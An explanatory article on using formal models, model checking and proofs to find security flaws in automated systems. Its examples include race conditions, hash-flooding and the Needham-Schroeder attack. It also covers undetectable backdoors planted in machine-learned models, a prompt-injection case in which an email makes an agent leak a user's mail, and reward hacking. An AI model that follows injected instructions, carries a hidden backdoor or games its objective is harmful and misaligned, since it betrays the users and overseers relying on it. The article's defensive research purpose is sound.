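# Finding security flaws in automated systems with formal models before they are exploited

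## Why automated systems have new kinds of flaws, and what a formal model is

In an automated system, an algorithm takes consequential actions without a person approving each one. Examples include programs that route stock orders, smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain), the software that maintains a cloud provider's address records, and AI agents, which connect a language model to tools for reading mail, editing files or running commands. A flaw is a property of a design or program that lets the system do something its owners would reject. It becomes a security problem when someone can trigger it to cause harm.

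A formal model is a description of a system in mathematics or logic, exact enough for a person or a computer to derive its consequences or search through them. Engineers use such models to look for flaws before a system goes into service. The approach goes back to Robert Floyd, Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, who worked out how to reason about small programs as mathematical objects. In *Formal Methods for Security*, a survey of the field, Basin (2021) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the industrial users of formal methods.

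### What changes when an algorithm acts alone

The plainest difference is speed. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had deployed new code incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function in a stock-order router. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, or about 1,500 a second, and that Knight lost more than $460 million. An internal system had emailed staff 97 times about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The failure was an accident, but staff would have been no better placed to stop it if an attacker had set off the same function. AI agents can work at a similar pace. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted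 in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that a coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a developer's files at that speed.

A flaw in a program also affects every request and every copy of the program. Warszawski and Bailis (2017), in *ACIDRain*, examined 12 popular online-shop programs and found 22 flaws that let a customer steal goods, overspend gift cards or corrupt stock records by sending several requests at once. In three of the programs, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it without limit. About 2 million websites ran the affected software, so an attacker who learned to exploit one shop could do the same to any other that used the same program. Repeating an attack on a single site can be enough to destroy it. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, overdrew one account after another, and took every coin the exchange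 held, causing it to shut down.

Parts that each work properly can fail in combination. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a case from Amazon's cloud business. A program called the Planner writes plans that list which network addresses should serve DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans, and they run independently so that the others can carry on if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the one in force. On 19 October 2025, one Enactor stalled after making this check. Another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then applied its old plan over the newer one because its check was out of date. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in one AWS region. The automation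 could not repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand, and the disruption to AWS services lasted more than 14 hours.

AI agents can fail together in the same way. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two agents at once on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services, matching the version then in use. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and B read the version number before A had repaired the service. Both reported success, but the cluster ended up with a trial copy of the faulty version, waiting to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up on the good version. The agents never changed the same object, but each relied on information that the other's work made out of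 date. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues more generally that some behaviour of interacting agents, including collusion and cascading failures, can't be predicted by studying each agent alone. That argument rests mostly on a taxonomy of threats, while the cluster run is a measured example of a simpler kind of failure.

Some automated systems work out for themselves how to reach a high score that their designers have defined, and they may do so in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers wanted it to stop bumping into things. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors at the back. Schneier expected such exploits to appear first where rules and goals are explicit and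 digital, as in finance, and thought the vagueness of most human institutions gave them some protection for now. Automated systems mostly lack that protection because programs need explicit rules to run. Human traders also look for gaps in explicit rules, for instance by manipulating a price that a lending program relies on.

Learned components add a further difficulty because nobody has written down what they should do. Programmers state the rules of ordinary software directly, but the developers of a neural network adjust a very large set of numbers until the network behaves well on examples. According to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), even the designers therefore cannot reliably predict what the network will do with a new input, including one very similar to the training examples, and good behaviour in testing does not rule out bad behaviour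 later. In one of Rescorla's cases, an agent summarises an email whose text causes the agent to leak the user's other mail (an instance of prompt injection). The network is an exact calculation on known numbers, but no one has defined, in terms of inputs and outputs, which sentences in an email an agent ought to act on, so there is no statement to check the network against.

### Model, specification and adversary

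Bau and Mitchell argue in *Security Modeling and Analysis* (2011) that people can determine whether a system is secure only after specifying how it behaves, what attackers can do, and which properties should hold. A formal model of the system's behaviour usually consists of a set of states, a starting state, and rules for moving from one state to the next. A run is a sequence of states that the rules allow.

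The specification states exactly what the system must always or never do. Most security specifications rule out something bad. The simplest are invariants, which must hold in every state the system can reach. Basin's example is that only the owner of a file may view its content. Others concern the order of events, such as the rule that a user must enter a PIN before withdrawing money. A finite run can show that a system breaks either kind of rule, because nothing later can undo the breach. A concrete run of the model that breaks the specification is called a counterexample. If it includes an attacker's moves, an engineer can often read it as instructions for the attack.

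Some security properties do not fit this scheme. Suppose an encryption routine takes slightly longer with some keys than with others, so that an observer who times it learns something about the key. No single run shows the leak, so the counterexample is a pair of runs with different keys whose times differ.

The adversary model lists what the modeller assumes an attacker can see, know and do. Basin points out that access controls may protect a disk from an attacker on the network but not from one who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere. Whether the disk is secure therefore depends on the adversary model.

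Faithfulness is how well the model matches the real system, and how well the specification matches what people want. Nobody can prove it mathematically, because the real system and people's wishes are not mathematical objects. People may also discover only later what they wanted. Bau and Mitchell recall that an email system originally had to deliver every message to its address. Then spam arrived, and users realised that the system should deliver only the mail they wanted and set aside the rest.

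### Two withdrawals from one account

In the cases of the gift cards, the AWS outage and the trial copy, a program checks something, the answer changes, and the program acts on the old answer. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and research on it in file systems goes back at least to 1996. It has now turned up in AI agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 realistic agent tasks by hand and judged that 56 contained a possible case, though they did not carry out attacks. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes follow-up work that found exploitable cases across ten open-source browser agents.

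The pattern is small enough to work through completely. An account holds 100. Two programs, A and B, each try to withdraw 80, and each does so in two steps:

- **Check:** read the balance, and stop if it is below 80.
- **Deduct:** subtract 80 from the balance.

The specification is that the balance never falls below zero. The adversary is a customer who can start both withdrawals at any moment but cannot alter the programs or the stored balance. A state of the model consists of the balance and how far each program has got.

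Each program must check before it deducts, and otherwise the steps can come in any order. That gives 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 orders.

| Order of the steps | Result of the checks | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| A checks, A deducts, B checks, B deducts | B's check fails, so B stops without deducting | 20 |
| B checks, B deducts, A checks, A deducts | A's check fails, so A stops without deducting | 20 |
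| A checks, B checks, A deducts, B deducts | Both pass | −60 |
| A checks, B checks, B deducts, A deducts | Both pass | −60 |
| B checks, A checks, A deducts, B deducts | Both pass | −60 |
| B checks, A checks, B deducts, A deducts | Both pass | −60 |

In the last four orders, both checks come before either deduction, so each of those rows is a counterexample. Listing all the orders is certain to reveal the flaw, but reading program A or B alone would not, because neither overdraws the account when it runs by itself.

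Poloniex, another Bitcoin exchange, lost 12.3% of its funds in 2014 to nearly the same attack. The owner, quoted in the trade magazine CIO, said that several withdrawals placed at almost the same instant all went through and left a negative balance. Such flaws are still common in web software. *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, reports finding 18 previously unknown ones while examining 14 web applications. In one online shop, a customer with two accounts open in two browsers could redeem a single-use coupon twice by confirming both orders at once.

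A test can easily miss the flaw. Four of the six orders fail, but the orders are not equally common in practice. Suppose each program deducts one millisecond after its check, and a tester starts the two programs at independent random moments within the same second. Both checks come before either deduction only if the programs start within a millisecond of each other, which happens in about one run in 500. A tester who repeats the trial 100 times has roughly an 82% chance of seeing no failure. Warszawski and Bailis similarly explain that the flaws survive in shop software because ordinary requests seldom arrive close enough together. An attacker, however, can choose when to send requests and can send thousands of them.

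The fix is to make the check and the deduction one indivisible step. Only two orders are then possible, A first or B first, and both end with a balance of 20 and one refused withdrawal.

That removes the flaw in the model, but in a real system somebody has to make the step indivisible, which is harder than it sounds. The usual tool is a database transaction, which groups several operations together. Warszawski and Bailis show that a withdrawal wrapped in a transaction can still go through twice under the weaker settings that databases often use by default, unless the programmer also locks the record. Of the 22 flaws they found, 17 came from incorrect use of transactions and persisted even under the strongest settings. Lilienthal and Hong tried the equivalent repair on AI agents by fusing pairs of tool calls into one. In a test on messaging tasks, the average gap between the two calls fell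 from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Because a gap remains, a model with an indivisible step would overstate the safety of the fused tool.

The specification needs as much care as the model. In Warszawski and Bailis's version of the example, each program subtracts the withdrawal from the balance it read earlier and writes back the result. With the numbers used here, in four of the six orders both programs write 20, and the customer leaves with 160 from an account that held 100. The specification still holds, because the balance never falls below zero in any order. Catching this flaw requires a specification that limits the total paid out.

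### What testing, fuzzing, model checking and proof cover

A test runs the real program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. It exercises everything the program depends on, including the database and its settings, which a model may represent incorrectly. But it covers only the runs the tester thought of, with whatever timing occurred during the test.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs, which can include ones that nobody thought of, to see whether it misbehaves. Suppose the withdrawal program accepts any number as the amount. A fuzzer would soon try −80, which passes the check (100 is more than −80) and raises the balance to 180. The fuzzer needs a way to recognise this as misbehaviour, such as a rule that a withdrawal may never increase the balance. Unless the fuzzer also varies the timing of requests, it will probably miss the double withdrawal,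 for the same reason that the tester did.

In model checking, a computer searches every state a model can reach for a counterexample. The checker tracks states instead of orders, because two orders that reach the same state have the same possible futures. The account example has 11 reachable states, and in one of them the balance is −60. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) applied the method to a simplified version of the AWS system with one Planner and two Enactors. The rule was that the addresses must stay valid even when an older plan has replaced a newer one. The model checker, Spin, stored 23,201 states and found a run that breaks the rule, in which the slower Enactor brings an old plan back into force and the faster one deletes it. Younas then removed the flaw by making the problematic statements indivisible. Younas knew what to look for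 and had to guess at details AWS has not published, so the exercise is weak evidence that someone would have found the flaw beforehand. It does show that a model this small can contain the flaw.

Size is the main obstacle to such searches. If ten programs withdraw from the account at once, their 20 steps can occur in about 2.4 quadrillion orders. Merging orders into states helps a lot, but the number of states still tends to rise steeply with each added participant. *Token Coherence* (2026), which proposes a way for AI agents to share a document, includes a check of three agents that covers about 2,400 states. The paper says the result should also hold for ten agents because the design treats them all alike, but it does not verify this. Modellers therefore limit what the checker has to search. In *TraceFix* (2026), a method for repairing the rules by which agents coordinate, the checker covers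 every order of events in which no message queue exceeds a set length, and it reports any run that would exceed that length as a violation. Its results do not cover longer queues or anything the model leaves out.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose a program tries to withdraw an amount *a* from the repaired account, where withdrawals are indivisible and the balance *b* is at least zero. If *b* ≥ *a*, the new balance is *b* − *a*, which is at least zero. If *b* < *a*, the program refuses and the balance stays at *b*. So a balance that starts at zero or more never falls below zero, after any number of withdrawals by any number of programs in any order. No search through cases could establish that. The proof also holds for *a* = −80, which still leaves the customer 80 better off, because the specification has no rule against creating money.

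Real programs need much longer proofs, and people make mistakes in long proofs. In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies every step; this program is the core of a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). The proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted: the specification, the hardware model, the proof checker itself, and any compiler or operating system that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers can shrink this base. Basin describes projects that use theorems to link a program, its compiled code, the operating system and the processor design. Even in these projects, someone has to judge whether the specification is right and whether the physical chip behaves like its model.

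Better tools will not remove the need to choose between these methods. Rice's theorem, a result in logic, implies that no tool can correctly answer every question about the behaviour of every program. Every practical method therefore has limitations. It may raise false alarms, miss some flaws, handle only certain programs, or need an expert's help. Choosing between methods requires knowing which flaws each one finds and what it leaves out.

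## Proofs that a kind of flaw exists

In the bank-account example, a short proof showed that no sequence of withdrawals could overdraw the repaired account. A proof can also show that every system with a certain design has a flaw. This requires only a description of the design, so researchers can do it before anyone attacks a real system. They have written such proofs about hash tables, which much software uses to look things up, and about machine-learned models trained by an outside company. Researchers have confirmed the hash-table flaw in real programs many times, but they have much less evidence of the flaw in real learned models.

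### Keys chosen to collide

A hash table stores items under keys, such as names or web addresses. A hash function turns each key into a number that determines which of many buckets the key goes in. Keys in the same bucket form a list. Before inserting a new key, the program usually compares it with every key already in its bucket to check for a duplicate.

Suppose a program inserts *n* keys into *b* buckets. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of keys, and the program compares a pair only if both keys share a bucket. If the hash function scatters keys at random, that happens with probability 1/*b*, so the program makes about *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*b*) comparisons. For 100,000 keys and 100,000 buckets, this is about 50,000, or half a comparison per key. If all the keys land in one bucket, the program has to compare every pair:

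0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2

For 100,000 keys, that is about 5 billion comparisons. Doubling the number of keys roughly quadruples the work.

Programmers knew about this worst case but ignored it because random keys are extremely unlikely to all collide. Crosby and Wallach (2003) pointed out in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* that an attacker's keys are not random. Colliding keys always exist. If each of the *b* buckets held at most *n* − 1 keys, the table would hold at most *b*(*n* − 1), so among any *b*(*n* − 1) + 1 keys at least *n* share a bucket. With the numbers above, a search through about 10 billion candidates is certain to find 100,000 keys that share a bucket. The attacker can run this search on their own computer, and weaknesses in common hash functions made it far quicker.

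The argument applies to any hash table that meets three conditions. The attacker must know the hash function, which must always give the same result for the same key. The attacker must be able to supply or predict the keys. Enough keys must reach the program to cause a noticeable delay. The argument holds whatever language the program is written in, even if the code does exactly what the programmer intended.

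Crosby and Wallach then attacked real programs. They tested two versions of the programming language Perl that had different hash functions, and used the keys that collided in one version as the comparison for the other.

| Program | Comparison input | Colliding input |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1, about 90,000 keys | under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0, about 90,000 keys | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |
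| Bro, a network intrusion detector, about 65,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Squid, a web cache, about 143,000 addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes |

The Bro result matters most for security because an attacker could blind the detector before trying something else. A stream of packets slower than a dial-up connection made Bro drop 71% of its traffic, though Bro was watching only for port scans in this test and Crosby and Wallach had shortened one of its timeouts. Squid slowed by only 1.7 milliseconds per request. A fourth program, the DJBDNS cache, was less vulnerable because it stops searching a list after 100 entries. Most programs can't do this because, unlike a cache, they have to keep all the data they receive.

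Eight years later, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that much of the web was still exposed. Their advisory, published by the consultancy n.runs (2011), lists PHP 5, Java, ASP.NET and V8 (Google's JavaScript engine) as fully vulnerable, and PHP 4, Python and Ruby as partly vulnerable. Web platforms commonly put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table automatically, so a site could be vulnerable even if its programmers never used one. A single 2 MB request could take up about 44 minutes of processor time on Tomcat, a Java web server. PHP's time limits typically stopped the work after 30 or 60 seconds, but an attacker could still keep one processor core busy by sending 70 to 100 kilobits a second.

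Part of the reason is that each language had its own hash function and needed its own repair. According to the advisory, the 2003 paper had led Perl and one version of Ruby to change theirs. Crosby and Wallach had also met designers who avoided safer hash functions, which standard textbooks already recommended, because they feared slowing their programs down. People also disagreed about whose flaw it was. Oracle decided that Java itself needed no repair, while Tomcat's developers limited a request to 10,000 parameters by default. With that limit, the formula gives at most about 50 million comparisons.

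### Keyed hashing

The general remedy is for a program to choose a secret random number when it starts and mix it into every hash. An attacker who knows the function but not the secret cannot work out collisions in advance. This is called "keyed hashing" because cryptographers call the secret a key, though it is unrelated to the keys in the table.

Crosby and Wallach recommended a type of keyed hashing with a proof that any two given keys are unlikely to collide, but the proof does not cover an attacker who can observe the hash table in use. Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, explained that looking up a key takes slightly longer if another key shares its bucket. Because the recommended function was linear, an attacker who detected a few collisions from these delays could calculate as many more as needed.

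Aumasson and Bernstein therefore asked for a hash function that stays safe even if the attacker sees every result. Cryptographers state such requirements as a security game, which defines what the attacker may do and what counts as winning. In this game, a referee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee answers the attacker's queries with real hash values, computed with a random secret. If it lands tails, the referee answers with random numbers, giving the same number again if the attacker repeats a query. The attacker can choose each query after seeing the previous answers, then guesses how the coin landed. The hash function is *pseudorandom* if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess right noticeably more than half the time.

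Anyone who could predict a new key's bucket better than chance could use those predictions to win the game. So if the function is pseudorandom, the attacker has to find collisions by trial and error on the victim's server. To get 100,000 keys into the same bucket of a table with 100,000 buckets, the attacker would have to send about 10 billion keys instead of 100,000. The attack is still possible, but much less worthwhile.

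SipHash is Aumasson and Bernstein's design for such a function. They expected it to be pseudorandom, partly because their own attempts to break it had failed, but they did not prove it. It was also fast enough to use, taking 141 processor cycles to hash 16 bytes, compared with 82 and 126 for two popular functions without this protection. In *SipHash*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, Donenfeld recommends it as a replacement for some uses of several older functions.

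Even so, the flaw keeps coming back. Python added a secret to its hash function in 2012, but Aumasson and Bernstein could recover it from two hash values. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes two recent lapses in Node.js, which uses V8 to run JavaScript on servers. In the first, which the project addressed in July 2025, a switch to a new hash function had left its constants fixed and public. In the second, addressed in March 2026, V8 had been hashing strings that look like whole numbers without a secret. A message of about 2 MB could hang a powerful laptop for around half a minute.

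V8 recovers the original number from its hash to save time, so the developers needed a keyed function that V8 could quickly reverse. They accepted a weaker guarantee than SipHash is designed to provide. They assumed that attackers cannot see hash values and that network noise makes timing attacks impractical. Aumasson and Bernstein had deliberately avoided relying on such assumptions.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

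Security games can also show that a defence is impossible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every test the bank runs, but the company has hidden a backdoor in it. Using a secret it has kept, the company can alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it, and it can sell this service to applicants.

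In their game, the referee again tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and on tails produces one with a backdoor. A detector, which can be any algorithm, examines the model and answers "backdoor" or "clean". Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P("backdoor" when there is one) − P("backdoor" when there is none) |

A detector that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. "Undetectable" means that every efficient detector has an advantage close to 0. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. In the black-box version of the game, the detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, it receives the complete model, including every internal number.

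Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training method if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret can produce. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so nobody without the secret can find an input that exposes the backdoor. Someone who examines the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

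The white-box theorems cover two simple kinds of network, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company can use the bank's own data and run the prescribed training algorithm faithfully, tampering only with the random numbers by hiding a pattern in them. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on similar assumptions. Other researchers had already shown that anyone who could tell the patterned numbers from random ones could also solve these lattice problems.

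The proof uses a reduction to connect the detector to the pattern. A cryptographer with a batch of numbers, either random or patterned, could use them as the first layer and train the rest of the network in the normal way. Random numbers would give a clean model, and patterned numbers would give one with a backdoor. An efficient detector would therefore reveal which numbers the cryptographer had, and so lead to a solution of the lattice problems. If nobody can solve those problems efficiently, no such detector exists. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also rules out detectors that nobody has invented yet.

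This makes it hard to certify that small changes to an input cannot flip a model's decision. Suppose a training method covered by the theorems produced models with exactly that property. A backdoored copy would lack it on every input, yet any efficient test that passed the honestly trained models would pass the backdoored ones almost as often. The bank would need evidence about how the company trained the model, because it could not tell from the finished model whether the property held.

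Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in some kinds of model escape every efficient inspection. Their conclusion that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than this result, because inspectors can still find many cruder backdoors. The proof of undetectability also covers only the model itself. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the lattice-based backdoor and points out that each use makes the same change to an input. A bank that kept its records might notice the repetition.

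A more serious gap is that the 2022 definition does not require the secret to give its holder more power than everyone else has. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that in the lattice-based version, an outsider can efficiently find stronger manipulations without the secret. The theorem is still correct, but it does not guarantee the advantage over outsiders that the example of selling loan approvals depends on.

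Bogdanov and colleagues prove a theorem that does supply one, for a different kind of harm. Their secret makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, and they measure its strength as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output gap when using the secret)

A strength above 1 means that knowing the secret helps, and this backdoor's strength can be exponentially large. The backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The theorem holds only under tight restrictions. The network's first layer must be random and fixed, and it must compress *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

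The bound on the detector's advantage is proportional to √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues used *n* = 784 and *m* = 256 in their small demonstration on pictures of clothing, which makes √(*m*/*n*) about 0.57. The theorem guarantees very little at that size, and they left the exact figure for future work.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a bank can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, it could treat every model as if it had one. The 2022 paper considers several ways to do this, all with drawbacks. The bank could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a company can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged. The bank could add random noise to each application and average the model's answers. This works if the bank knows roughly how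 large the backdoor's changes are, but fails if the company knows about the noise and uses larger changes. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training alone, and the approach is much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the company's expertise.

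Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more promising method. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, we can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

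A backdoor is worse than random error because the attacker chooses the input. The defender therefore never submits that input to the model. If the correct answers follow a linear function, for instance, the answer for *x* equals the answer for *x* + *r* minus the answer for *r*. The defender can choose *r* at random, so that *x* + *r* and *r* each look like an ordinary input, on which the model is usually right, and then subtract the two answers. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input lacks this protection because every copy stays close to the attacker's input, and the attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that region.

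The method requires assumptions about the data but none about the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that no method can work for every kind of data. It is not known whether loan decisions or photographs have enough of this structure, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

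Work from 2026 has not closed that gap. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) urges researchers to invest in ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, and cites theoretical work by others that has explored this. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two widely used types of image classifier and tried five existing defences, including pruning and added noise. None of them neutralised the backdoor without making the model useless.

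### From possible to present

A proof of this kind shows that a flaw can exist under stated assumptions. Finding out whether a particular system has the flaw, and whether anyone is exploiting it, requires observation. For hash tables, it is easy to test for the flaw by feeding the program colliding keys and timing it, though the result can differ between installations. Cheung notes that Express, a web framework for Node.js, accepts only 100 KB per request by default, so the most extreme slowdown does not occur on every server. The security company OffSeq (2026) found public code for attacking the number-string flaw but, as of 29 October 2026, no reports of its use in a real attack.

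The evidence for undetectable backdoors so far comes from researchers who planted them themselves. Their experiments show that backdoors inspired by the theory can work in realistic models, but do not establish the theory's full guarantee for those models. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a proof for standard image classifiers, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 in its tests. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. That paper's backdoor also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a client with a clean model for comparison might notice.

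The theorems about undetectable backdoors also apply only to attackers who control the training process or the model's internal numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that nobody can install a cryptographic backdoor just by adding bad examples to the training data. The company that trains a model is therefore a more plausible culprit than a stranger who posts misleading text online.

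The theorems do not show how many deployed models contain such a backdoor, or make it more likely that a given company has planted one. Inspectors have not found one, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they would find nothing even if one did. Better evidence would have to come from outside the model, such as a leaked secret, an insider's account, records of how the company generated its random numbers, or logs in which the same small change keeps appearing in unrelated inputs.

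## Computer searches through models of protocols and services

The proofs about hash tables and backdoors cover whole classes of design, but an engineer can use model checking to check a single design. In the bank-account example, the search only had to cover the possible orders of four steps. A protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages between computers, needs a larger search because an attacker on the network may also read, withhold, alter and invent messages.

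### An attacker who controls the network

Most of these searches use an adversary model that goes back to Dolev and Yao (1983). Their attacker can obtain any message on the network and is also a legitimate user, so other users may start conversations with the attacker in good faith. In the standard version, which Syverson and Cervesato describe in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (2001), every message passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it. However, the attacker can't decrypt a message without the right key, and the model leaves out guessing and statistical attacks.

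Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) pointed out that an attacker might read protected messages without breaking the encryption, by starting conversations with other users and exploiting their responses.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), by Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses five rules to define what such an attacker can produce. The notation *B* ⊢ *m* means that someone who holds the set of messages *B* can produce the message *m*, and {*m*}*k* means *m* encrypted with the key *k*.

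- If *m* is in *B*, then *B* ⊢ *m*. The attacker can repeat anything they have seen.
- If *B* ⊢ *m* and *B* ⊢ *m*′, then *B* ⊢ *m*.*m*′. The attacker can join two messages.
- If *B* ⊢ *m*.*m*′, then *B* ⊢ *m* and *B* ⊢ *m*′. The attacker can split a joined message.
- If *B* ⊢ *m* and *B* ⊢ *k*, then *B* ⊢ {*m*}*k*. The attacker can encrypt with any key they hold.
- If *B* ⊢ {*m*}*k* and *B* ⊢ *k*⁻¹, then *B* ⊢ *m*. The attacker can decrypt with the matching key *k*⁻¹.

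Under these rules, an attacker without the matching key cannot read an encrypted message or change part of it, but can still forward the whole message to someone else.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It was meant to let two users, Alice and Bob, each confirm that they are talking to the other. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob has the secret key that decrypts it. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a user generates for a single run. Alice's nonce is *Na* and Bob's is *Nb*. In the table, {…}Bob means "encrypted with Bob's public key".

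| Message | Sender and receiver | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to key server | Alice, Bob (a request for Bob's key) |
| 2 | Key server to Alice | Bob's public key and name, with the server's signature |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | {*Na*, Alice}Bob |
| 4 | Bob to key server | Bob, Alice (a request for Alice's key) |
| 5 | Key server to Bob | Alice's public key and name, with the server's signature |
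| 6 | Bob to Alice | {*Na*, *Nb*}Alice |
| 7 | Alice to Bob | {*Nb*}Bob |

Messages 1, 2, 4 and 5 only fetch keys. Denning and Sacco pointed out in 1981 that nothing in these messages shows that a key is current, so an attacker can replay an old one. Lowe set this weakness aside by assuming that everyone already has the right keys.

The other three messages seem to authenticate Alice and Bob to each other. Only Bob can open message 3, so Alice concludes that he is there when *Na* comes back in message 6. Bob concludes the same about Alice when *Nb* comes back in message 7, because only she can open message 6.

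Bob's conclusion is wrong. *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes how a dishonest user, here called Mallory, can pose as Alice. The attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory.

| Step | Sender and receiver | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | {*Na*, Alice}Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | {*Na*, Alice}Bob |
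| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Mallory intercepts it | {*Na*, *Nb*}Alice |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice | {*Na*, *Nb*}Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | {*Nb*}Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | {*Nb*}Bob |

Mallory cannot open Bob's reply in step 3, so Mallory forwards it to Alice, who can. Alice sees her own nonce and a new number, as she expects from Mallory at this point, and sends the new number back, encrypted so that Mallory can read it. Bob now believes he has a session with Alice. Mallory knows both nonces, which some people had suggested using to authenticate later messages. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can include them in a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Mallory's.

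Alice and Bob both follow the protocol correctly, and nobody breaks any encryption. The attack went unnoticed for 17 years.

### Finding the attack by search

In the 1996 paper, Lowe showed that a model checker called FDR could find the attack. The model has one process each for Alice, Bob and Mallory. Mallory's state consists of the nonces Mallory knows and the encrypted messages Mallory has seen but can't open. Under the specification, Alice may complete a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in it, and Bob may complete a session with Alice only if Alice has started one with him.

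The five rules allow infinitely many messages because the attacker can keep joining pieces together. Lowe kept the search finite by allowing only messages in the protocol's three encrypted formats, built from a fixed set of names, keys and nonces. Suppose three users have one key and one nonce each. Message 3 combines a key, a nonce and a name, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible versions. Message 6 also has 27 and message 7 has 9, for a total of 63. At the start, Mallory knows one nonce and can build 15 of the 63. Mallory can build 36 after learning Alice's nonce, and all 63 after also learning Bob's. Mallory can also replay messages without decrypting them. The model checker tries every available message at every state it reaches.

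FDR confirmed the part of the specification that protects Alice. For the part that protects Bob, it produced a counterexample of eight events: a request for a session with Mallory, Alice starting that session, and the six steps in the table. Checks like this typically took less than two minutes.

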